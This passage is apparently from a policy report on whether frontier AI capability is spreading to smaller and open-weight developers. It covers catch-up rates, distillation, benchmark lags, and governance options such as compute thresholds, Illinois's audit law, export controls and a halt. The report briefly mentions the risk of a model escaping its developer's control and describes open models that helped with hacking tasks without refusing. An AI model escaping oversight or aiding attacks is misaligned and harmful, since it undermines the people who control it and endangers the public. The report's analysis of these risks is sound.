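Groups that pool their chips over the internet are still far from the frontier, while a few well-funded followers are only months behind it. Neither fact settles whether AI development is becoming decentralised. The high-diffusion scenario consists of five separate claims, and each needs its own indicator. The readings in the last two columns of the table are untested proposals, and a planner could reasonably choose others.

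| Claim | Best indicator | What it can show | Main bias | New data | Reading for | Reading against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups can discover methods | A method's gain in a large run divided by its gain in a run 1,000 times smaller | Whether small runs reveal a method's value | Omits failed and secret methods | A few studies a year | Below 2 for most methods | Above 5 for most methods |
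| Methods spread quickly | Time from first demonstration to independent reproduction | How long secrecy protects a leader | Omits methods that nobody has reproduced, so spread looks too fast | Irregular, case by case | Under 6 months | Over 12 months |
| Modest compute is enough for training | Catch-up rate among models trained without a teacher | How fast old capabilities get cheaper to build | Guesswork about closed models' compute, and hidden distillation | About once a year | Above 10 | Below 4 |
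| Others have enough chips to run models | Share of working AI chips that the five largest developers use | How much capacity is left for everyone else | Guesses about how companies divide their chips | A few times a year | Below a third | Above two-thirds |
| Followers don't need the leaders' models | Change in the lag on private tests in the year after all leaders restrict access | Whether followers can progress alone | Followers can still use data they collected earlier | None until all leaders restrict access | Grows by less than 2 months | Grows by 5 months or more |

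### The reasoning behind the readings

The thresholds for discovery separate the Transformer from later refinements. The Transformer's gain grows about eightfold over a thousandfold range of compute, while the gain from later refinements stays about the same. When a method's gain grows with compute, the richest developers benefit most from it, though small groups may still be able to discover it.

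For the spread of methods, a follower who reproduces a method within six months has needed at most three months to work it out if training a model takes three. Twelve months is a long delay, equal to about seven releases, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

At a catch-up rate of 10 per year, a group with a hundredth of a leader's compute and no budget growth could match the leader's present model in two years. At a rate of 4, it would need more than three years. For a follower working alone, without distillation, the safest estimate at present is 3 to 6, which is closer to the case against decentralised, algorithm-driven progress.

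If the five largest developers used a third of the working chips, everyone else would have two chips for each of theirs, and if they used two-thirds, everyone else would have one for every two of theirs. Their estimated share at the end of 2025 was 38 to 51%, which is between these two cases. But most of the remaining chips are already committed to other work, so this indicator overstates the available supply.

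The thresholds in the last row come from the lag formula. It predicts that losing distillation would lengthen the lag by five months if distillation had been worth a factor of about 3, and by two months if it had been worth only 1.5. However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter US rules on renting chips in Asia arrived in late 2026 along with stronger defences against distillation, and that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. So if the lag of Chinese models grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

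Comparisons over time also need a stable scale. Versions 4.2 and 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index appeared three days apart in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, and version 5 followed in October. Epoch AI also re-estimates the ECI as new scores arrive. In 2025, it described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its 2026 table the two models are less than 3 points apart.

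### How a short lag fits with a large gap in compute

Most measures agree that the United States leads. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Statistics on released models also suggest that compute explains much of the progress at the frontier. Yet Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and a gap that large would seem to imply a longer lag than the one Epoch measured.

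Running the lag formula backwards shows how large the conflict is. If *G* is the compute gap and *t* the lag in years, then

*r × g = G^(1/t)*

These measurements count the lag back to when the leader was at the follower's present level, so *g* is the yearly growth of the leader's compute and *r* is the catch-up rate. With a tenfold gap and a four-month lag, the two together must be worth a factor of 10³, or 1,000, each year. With a seven-month lag they need to be worth only about 50. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, the catch-up rate has to be:

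| Lag | Threefold gap | Tenfold gap | Twentyfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 | 250 | 2,000 |
| 7 months | 1.6 | 13 | 42 |
| 10 months | 0.9 | 4 | 9 |

No published estimate of the catch-up rate has a central value near 250, but 13 is quite plausible. (A rate below 1 would mean that methods had become less efficient, so a threefold gap and a ten-month lag can't both be right.) The conflict therefore comes mainly from combining the shortest lag estimate with a large compute gap, and either number could be wrong.

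One possibility is that the gap in single training runs is smaller than the gap in company budgets, which also pay for experiments and for serving customers. If MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth of what Anthropic did, Anthropic spent more than 20 times their average. The gap in training runs looks smaller, but not by enough to remove the conflict. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 7 to 11 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7 × 10^24) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24), and both Chinese models are newer than GPT-5. Epoch AI has no figure for GPT-5.5, which came out the day before V4 Pro, but if it took more compute than GPT-5, the gap between models of the same age is even wider.

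These figures allow a more direct check. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. A sevenfold saving in that time implies a catch-up rate of about 15. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and if it is off by a factor of two either way, the rate could be anywhere from 6 to 40.

A follower's own account suggests much slower progress. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that new designs, training recipes and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. If the 2.5 is right and the rate of 15 applies to Moonshot as well as DeepSeek, something else must account for the remaining factor of 6. Better post-training, distillation and tuning to benchmarks could all contribute.

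Distillation alone could remove most of the conflict. If it is worth a factor of 3, a tenfold gap is effectively just over threefold, and even a four-month lag needs a catch-up rate of only 9. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* argues that distillation can also make the lag look shorter than it is, because distilled models do worse on unusual tasks.

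That makes it hard to separate the effects of distillation from those of benchmarks that overstate how good open models are. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of it, the best open model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also covers different tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole change. The open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind.

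Even two measures from the same company can give very different impressions. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, a model only 64 days older. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60% and K3.1 Pro 37%. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* cited tests of financial work when it reported in November that the gap had narrowed again. It mentioned the rebuilt index but not the index's finding that the gap had widened.

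Unreleased models lengthen the true lag further. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They put the delay for Fable 5 at 114 days, if Anthropic finished training the closely related Mythos in mid-February. Followers hold their models back too, so only the difference between the delays matters. If a leader waits four months and a follower one, a measured lag of seven months means a true lag of ten, and a tenfold gap then needs a catch-up rate of only 4.

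The benchmark problem and the unreleased models together seem enough to explain the conflict, and distillation seems to account for any remainder. The smaller gap in training runs adds little to the explanation. A lag of seven to ten months and a tenfold gap fit catch-up rates of 4 to 13, well within the published range. Compute can therefore determine who reaches a new level first, even though a tenfold advantage gives a lead of less than a year at these rates.

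### Why signs cannot simply be added

A planner who wants one probability can combine the indicators with Bayes' rule. The planner starts with the odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For each new piece of evidence, the planner multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

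Suppose a planner gives a high-diffusion world a probability of 20%, which is odds of 0.25. Three signs then appear, each twice as likely in such a world as in a concentrated one. If they are independent, the odds become

*0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2*

and the probability is 2/3, or 67%. But if all three come from the same benchmarks, the second and third add almost nothing. The odds only double once, to 0.5, and the probability is nearer 33%. If the second and third each add half as much as an independent sign would (a factor of 1.41 instead of 2), the answer is 50%.

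The published lags have this problem. Scher's catch-up rate, Dborin's forecast and FutureSearch's forecast, described below, all rely on versions of the Artificial Analysis index. Almost all the data in *How far behind are open models*, the comparison of 17 benchmarks, come from Epoch AI's collection, which overlaps with the ECI's data. That comparison does offer some better evidence, because its public and private tests are entirely separate and both show the lag growing since January 2025. However, the two sets cover many of the same models, and the same AI system made the first decision about which results to accept in both.

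The factor of 2 also needs a reason. A short open-weight lag may be likely in a high-diffusion world, say 80%, but distillation makes it likely in a concentrated world too. If the probability in a concentrated world is 60%, seeing a short lag multiplies the odds of high diffusion by only 1.33, which raises a 20% probability to 25%.

A simple precaution is to group the indicators by data source and count each group once. Benchmark scores form one group, chip sales and electricity consumption a second, and training experiments a third. If the benchmarks double the odds and the chip data halve them, the planner's estimate returns to 20%, however many studies each group contains.

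### Early signs, late signs and missing data

A small developer can match a leader on a benchmark only after somebody discovers a method and the developer reproduces it, then trains and releases a model. The cost of discovery and the time to independent reproduction can therefore change months before the benchmark lag does. If several groups with a few dozen chips found methods that also worked in large runs, that would be an early sign of decentralisation, even if the lag stayed at eight months.

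Early signs can also point the other way. Tom's Hardware suggests that limits on renting chips and on distillation could lengthen Chinese developers' lag to nine months, up from three to six months in September. The article shows no calculation, but its reasoning starts from what developers need to train their next models, so it can give a warning before any test does. However, early signs are few, and one unusual case can mislead.

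Some of the most useful data never leave the companies:

- The training compute of closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- The date on which a leader first had a capability, which would correct the lag for unreleased models.
- The compute that went into discovering and confirming each method, including the failures.
- How much of a follower's training data came from another developer's model.
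- The date on which a rival first used an unpublished method, which would show how well secrecy works.

The first two would do most to settle the conflict between compute and lag, because the calculation depends on little else.

### Forecasts that an open-weight model will lead

Forecasts about open models are often about whether one will match a fixed target, which is much easier than taking the lead. The question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* was whether an open model would have GPT-4's capabilities before 2027, and the answer was yes. A play-money market, Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, gave an 86% chance of this happening by the end of 2026. Its rules require the open model to win on at least one major benchmark category, and Kimi K2.6 had already passed Opus 4.5 in April on Cloutier and colleagues' broader tests. Another Manifold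 market, *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA*, is about whether open models will be within 7 percentage points of the frontier. A commenter there points out that it would almost always resolve as yes if the benchmark became saturated.

Forecasts of the lag between closed and open models have a poor record. In a 2024 forecasting question, copied on Manifold, the researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that open models had trailed closed ones by a steady 24 months since GPT-2. His latest example was the largest version of Llama 3, which matched GPT-4. Meta released it 16 months after GPT-4, so the lag is about 24 months only if counted from the end of GPT-4's training. Within a year, open models were matching closed ones in less than nine months.

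Dborin's projection that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026 failed in the other direction. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months, which made the trend look persuasive. But Dborin found that much of the improvement came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests grew moderately. Projecting the combined index forward in a straight line therefore meant treating rapid catching up in coding as progress in every field.

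FutureSearch has published the most carefully specified forecast of leadership. It gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be the single best model on a major combined leaderboard for at least 25% of days in 2027. It puts the chance that an open model takes first place at all, perhaps during a pause in closed releases, at 35 to 45%. The model would then have to lead for a total of 91 days, with ties counting as half days. These estimates imply that an open model that reached first place would have about a one in three chance of leading for long enough, which is reasonable because the median lead has lasted only about seven weeks.

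The forecast appears to be the work of an AI system. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, such systems now do better than the general public but worse than the best human forecasters. Its evidence is also from mid-2026, when the best open model was 9 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind at 47. Part of the increase in the gap comes from the new version of the index, but the forecast's 13% now looks somewhat too high.

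State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a related prediction that a Chinese developer would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. That prediction, still unresolved in July 2026, is a better test of whether the ability to build frontier models is spreading, because it doesn't depend on who chooses to publish weights.

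## Plans that act through a few large developers

If only a few organisations can build the most capable models, a government can manage AI by dealing with those organisations. Kembery lists three features of compute-heavy AI that make this practical. Large data centres are expensive, so regulators have few developers to watch. Training compute roughly predicts a model's abilities before the model exists. Officials can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects. All three advantages weaken as the ability to build good models spreads, but some plans depend on them much more than others.

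### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must look for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An open licence doesn't remove these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A scientific panel can intervene over a smaller model, but Kembery notes that otherwise the developer decides whether it is safe to release.

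This approach weakens as methods improve, because the threshold stays fixed. The lag formula gives the time until a developer just under the threshold could train a capability that first appeared far above it. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 50 times as much compute as the EU's threshold and 5 times the 10^26 operations in Illinois's law.

| Catch-up rate | First trained at 5 times the threshold | At 50 times | At 100 times |
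|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 43 months | 50 months |
| 6 | 11 months | 26 months | 31 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 16 months | 18 months |
| 60 | 5 months | 11 months | 13 months |

A developer working alone, at a catch-up rate of 3 to 6, would therefore need two and a half to four years to bring a capability from 100 times the threshold to below it. A developer that can learn from the leaders' models, at a rate of 10 to 20, would need one and a half to two years.

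Some very capable models may already be below the EU's threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matches GPT-5, and Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is 3% below the threshold. The estimate is too rough to establish whether the presumption applies to V4 Pro, but a slightly more efficient successor would clearly fall outside it.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training budgets grow. Only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Raising the threshold would keep the number manageable, but models below it would reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

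A threshold fails when the capabilities it was meant to cover become achievable below it faster than officials can respond. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, almost 13 months after the duties began, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. A hundredfold lag of about a year would therefore be a reasonable sign of failure.

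This year's amendments to the Act do not seem to have changed the threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes later dates for high-risk systems. The provisions that began to apply on 2 December concern intimate images, child abuse material and the marking of AI output (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026).

### Duties tied to company size

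Illinois's SB 315 uses a test of company size as well as a compute threshold. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that predates the governor's signature, sets two levels of duty. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliated companies, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, from 2028, pay for a yearly audit.

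The size test spares small companies the cost of an audit, on the assumption that they don't build the most dangerous models. Revenue is an imperfect guide to which companies do. At $2 per chip-hour, and with H100s running at 30% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $94 million, which a start-up could raise from investors before it had many customers. That investment wouldn't count towards the revenue limit, and nor would Z.ai's $65 billion valuation.

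The compute count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill doesn't mention the compute used for a teacher model, so a distilled model could stay below the 10^26 threshold while depending on a teacher far above it. However, the definition of a developer includes any "group of persons acting in concert". Volunteers who pooled their chips could therefore count, though their largest known run used only about a 200th of the threshold.

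The size test fails when companies below the revenue limit keep pace with those above it. A reasonable warning would be if models that the smaller companies trained themselves were less than six months behind the larger companies' models on private tests. Moving abroad wouldn't exempt a developer, since the law applies to anyone whose models are accessible to users in Illinois. But it is hard to see how the state would make an unwilling company in Beijing pay for an audit.

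Congress could replace the state's rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, uses the same 10^26 threshold and would bar states from imposing their own audit and reporting duties. But one of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). None of the mandatory federal proposals had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*).

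### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor also checks it, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports. The accord has no penalties or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify what the auditors must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*.

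At a later meeting, on 3 December, the companies committed to hiring an auditor by the end of the month and to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

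Six companies can agree on such things quickly, and each loses less by being careful if its main rivals are careful too. The difficulty is that other developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, haven't signed. If open-weight models trail by six to eight months, equivalents of the signatories' September models will become available for anyone to download sometime between late March and late May 2027, only two to four months after the minimum standards are due.

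The accord stops controlling a capability once a company outside it has that capability. Competition could also undermine the accord, because safeguards that slow a company down put it at a greater disadvantage as outsiders catch up. A clear sign of this would be if a signatory weakened a commitment and cited an outsider's release as the reason.

### Export controls on chips

US rules already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but the companies could apparently still rent them abroad. Chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

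The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close this route. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit, at one data centre or across several linked ones, is 12 million units of processing performance (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)), or about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

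750 H100s running at 30% of their peak speed would take about three and a half months to do a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, but 36 years to do one the size of Grok 4's. A developer within the limit could therefore repeat the successes of early 2025 but not train at the frontier. Chinese developers also have chips of their own, so the limit slows them down but doesn't stop them.

Export controls fail when a training run within the limit can produce a model near the frontier. An R1-sized run could match Grok 4 about 32 months after Grok 4's release at a catch-up rate of 6, or about 19 months after at a rate of 20. By then, the leaders will have more capable models. Export controls can therefore keep a rival behind for years, even though they only delay its access to any particular capability.

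The rule has weaknesses unrelated to diffusion. The bureau previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its controls, and it had backed a bill to extend its authority (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Both facts could help anyone who challenges the rule in court. The rule also removed an unenforced control on exporting model weights (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)), and a company that obtains another developer's weights doesn't need the chips to train them.

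### International limits and a halt

MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), proposes the most ambitious plan of this kind. Countries would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which MIRI calls an "Off Switch". They would later use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until researchers can show that it is safe to continue. MIRI thinks this could take decades.

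The plan depends on inspectors being able to find any training run that matters. If they missed 1,000 H100s, whoever hid them could do about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a 27th of Grok 4's training compute. At a catch-up rate of 3, better methods would make up the difference in three years. After ten years at that rate, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP and cost about $8,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

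This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because a halt would also slow the catch-up rate by preventing developers from testing methods in very large runs or distilling newer, better models. But even at a rate of 1.5, ten years would bring the cost down to about $8 million, which thousands of companies could afford. A halt fails once the compute needed falls below what inspectors can reliably detect, so how long it can last depends on the catch-up rate as much as on the treaty.

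MIRI recognises part of this problem. It says proliferation makes a coordinated pause harder by increasing the number of groups that can do frontier development, and it calls the halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy". It still prefers a halt because it rates the danger of losing control of AI as low under a halt and high if governments either leave companies alone or race to build advanced AI themselves. These ratings are MIRI's judgements, and readers who expect AI to be easier to control will find the downsides of a halt harder to accept.

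Governments are far from such an agreement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU, but that the United States opposes international regulation. Some bills in Congress would create ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, which would be a small domestic part of an Off Switch.

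### Whether a lead of months is worth having

Rules for leading developers could be useful even if followers catch up quickly. The companies with the largest budgets reach new general capabilities first, so they are usually the first to encounter new dangers. If one of them has to report that its model can break into well-defended networks, everyone else gets some warning.

Other dangers, such as a model escaping its developer's control during internal research, may exist only inside the leading companies for a while. Illinois will require large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of such risks, normally every three months. Small developers' progress does not affect the value of these summaries until they too have models capable of escaping control.

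*Decisive Economic Advantage* gives another reason to act early. In its simulations of two competing economies, the leader's advantage fades under some assumptions and compounds under others, and the follower's interventions work much better while the gap is small. The simulations assume AI that can fully replace human labour, so they are weak evidence about present companies. Still, they suggest that a government that waits to see whether a lead will last may lose its best chance to affect it.

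How much time such rules provide depends mostly on who publishes weights. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 18 to 50 months to train a model with the same capability, but if one large follower publishes its weights, everyone has the capability after six to eight months. A rule that binds large followers and covers publication, as the EU's can, therefore provides much more time than one that binds only the leaders.

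Six to eight months is also short compared with how long governments take to act. Illinois's first audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law, long enough for open models to catch up with the frontier two or three times. When SaferAI, a non-profit, tested the open-weight GLM-5.2, the model refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. People who want help with dangerous tasks can therefore use a model that doesn't refuse them.

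Rules for leading developers may also push activity elsewhere. The best-documented example is the growth of chip rental in Southeast Asia, though that involved customers whom the US had cut off, not developers fleeing regulation. Developers gain little by moving if a law applies based on where their users are, as Illinois's does. Users can switch to a less careful developer much more easily than developers can move, and strict rules for closed models alone would encourage them to switch. A US framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities, separate from the September accord, reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

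The case for plans that act through a few large developers is strongest for dangers that arise while a developer is building its best model or using it privately. It is weakest for misuse that needs only one capable model and a few runs, because developers behind the leaders will soon have a model good enough for that misuse.

### Repairs and what they would cost

Regulators could lower compute thresholds as methods improve. At a catch-up rate of 6, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 2.8 × 10^23 after two years and 4.6 × 10^22 after three to keep covering the same capabilities. A training run at the three-year threshold would cost about $43,000. Regulators would then need to know what universities, start-ups and anyone else who rents a few servers were doing, probably by having cloud companies report on their customers. Supporters can reply that registering a training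 run is much less intrusive than needing permission for one. That is a fair answer for a few years, but it weakens as the threshold falls. Kembery adds that it is unclear what evidence and procedures regulators would use to adjust thresholds.

Regulators would not have to keep revising a threshold based on capability, as they would one based on compute. A rule could apply to any model that can, for instance, guide a novice through making a biological weapon, however little compute its training took. But a developer knows a model's compute in advance and its capabilities only after testing, and a small group may not test at all. To find the models the rule covers, officials would need access to many more models, and whoever designed the tests would have considerable power over which ones people could release. Regulators could narrow the search by fully testing only models that score close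 to a known dangerous model on ordinary benchmarks. That would work for models that developers publish or sell, but not for ones they keep hidden.

Rules on entities would cover everything a large developer does, including its experiments, internal use and distillation. They would apply to a company like OpenAI even if its next model needed less training compute than the last, and they require little surveillance of anyone else. The drawback is that officials and a few large companies would come to depend on each other, and companies with large legal departments would cope best with complicated rules. Kembery cites the wider worry that over-regulation could centralise power in some hands at the expense of others. Exempting small companies, as Illinois does, answers much of this objection, but it leaves out the developers that matter most if diffusion is high.

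The most drastic repair would be to slow the catch-up rate by limiting research on algorithms. Because the lag is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the rate, cutting the rate from 6 to 2.4 would double the hundredfold lag from 31 months to about 62. This would gain more time than any other repair, but it would also interfere the most with science.

A limit on publishing would be easier to enforce than a limit on research. But leading companies already keep most of their methods secret, so the limit would mainly affect universities and developers such as DeepSeek that still publish, and it would have little effect unless China joined in. It could also concentrate power, because the leaders would keep their private methods while everyone else lost the public ones. A narrower rule might cover only methods that save a lot of compute, with reviewers judging each case, but outsiders would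 have to trust the reviewers. MIRI's agenda raises the milder possibility of governments helping developers protect their algorithmic secrets. That would leave university research alone, but it would also increase the leaders' advantage.

Limits on conducting research would be far more intrusive. Many of the inventions in Barnett's inventory needed only a few chips, so inspectors would have to supervise individual servers and perhaps read the code running on them. Research that makes training cheaper also overlaps with a lot of ordinary computer science. Governments could instead restrict only large experiments, on the grounds that many methods are of little use until somebody confirms them at scale. This would slow the discovery of methods that depend on scale, but not the improvements in training data that Patel and Han found in small runs.

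A halt lasting decades would probably require limits on research, though one of two or three years probably would not. Supporters of a decades-long halt would therefore have to defend monitoring scientists as well as the halt itself.

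## Plans that assume capabilities will spread

Rules on chips, training runs and publication can delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but most can't prevent it. The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should use the delay to prepare. During this delay, called the adaptation buffer, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do with AI.

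Toner's argument is about fixed levels of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The compute needed to reach any such level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors in that world could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

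### How long the buffer has lasted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged the two models' hacking skills to be similar, and so did UK AISI on short tasks. If defenders had started in February on a defence that took six months to build, it would have been ready in August, two months after anyone could download GLM-5.2.

Two things could have closed that gap. Defenders could have learned of the capability before its release, or Z.ai could have held back the weights. If *D* is the time the defence takes, *L* the lag, *e* the defenders' head start and *h* the time for which the follower holds back its weights, then

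*months of exposure = D − (L + e + h)*

With *D* = 6 and *L* = 4, a head start of two months would have been enough. The buffer also depends on which test one uses:

| Closed model | Open-weight match | Test | Buffer | A six-month defence would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI's short tasks | 4 months | 2 months late |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK AISI's simulated networks | Just under 7 months | Just in time |
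| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | 4 months | 2 months late |

The last row is the most worrying, because Mythos Preview was a large jump in hacking skill. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, and this is only one benchmark. On Epoch AI's broader index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, level with models from before Mythos.

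Attackers take an interest in open-weight models soon after release. Within nine days of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to a security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That same week, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Governments can therefore waste much of a short buffer before anyone starts building a defence.

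Toner supports short delays in publishing weights, and also better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming. For example, companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people with biological weapons. A warning one month earlier counts as much in the formula as a lag one month longer, and it doesn't require anyone to restrict access to a model.

### Where a society can intervene

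Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a systematic way to look for defences. They describe a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI policy acts on the first two steps. Adaptation means taking the capability and its spread as given and reducing the damage at the last three steps.

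For an attack on a power grid, avoidance means discouraging attempts, for instance through better detection of intruders and agreements to prosecute them abroad. Defence means stopping an attempt from succeeding, for instance with AI tools that protect the grid's computers. Remedy means limiting the damage afterwards, through spare equipment, plans for rapid repair and compensation for victims. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples of what their framework can help identify, and don't claim that any of them would work well.

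The effects of measures at different steps multiply. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from a success. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve one of these numbers, the damage falls to an eighth. But if cheap models would have caused ten times as many attempts without these measures, damage still ends up 25% higher than before. Adaptation has to keep pace with the spread of the capability, because a defence that was adequate when a few states had the capability may be inadequate when thousands of criminals do.

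### Finding and fixing flaws first

Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak give selected defenders early access to the strongest models so they can find and fix flaws in widely used software. Mozilla used Mythos Preview this way on its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the results to better models and to its engineers' improved methods of steering the models and filtering out false alarms. Early access is therefore worth less to an organisation without such engineers.

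These programmes have found many flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counts about 1,550 serious ones that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that Glasswing alone has found over 10,000, some still unpublished. At June's rate, publishing that many would take more than six months. This rough comparison suggests that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

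The supply of flaws isn't running out, either. In November, OpenAI's restricted model GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown critical flaws in Firefox, even though Mozilla had already searched the code with several generations of frontier models (Clubic, *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*). It also wrote working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI had reported 304 critical flaws to the kernel's maintainers, with suggested fixes, and was still working on the others.

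Fixing a flaw can also expose it. Firefox is open source, so a fix often appears in its public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model was given only information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out in September and October. It built a working attack on all six, using about $1,000 of compute for each.

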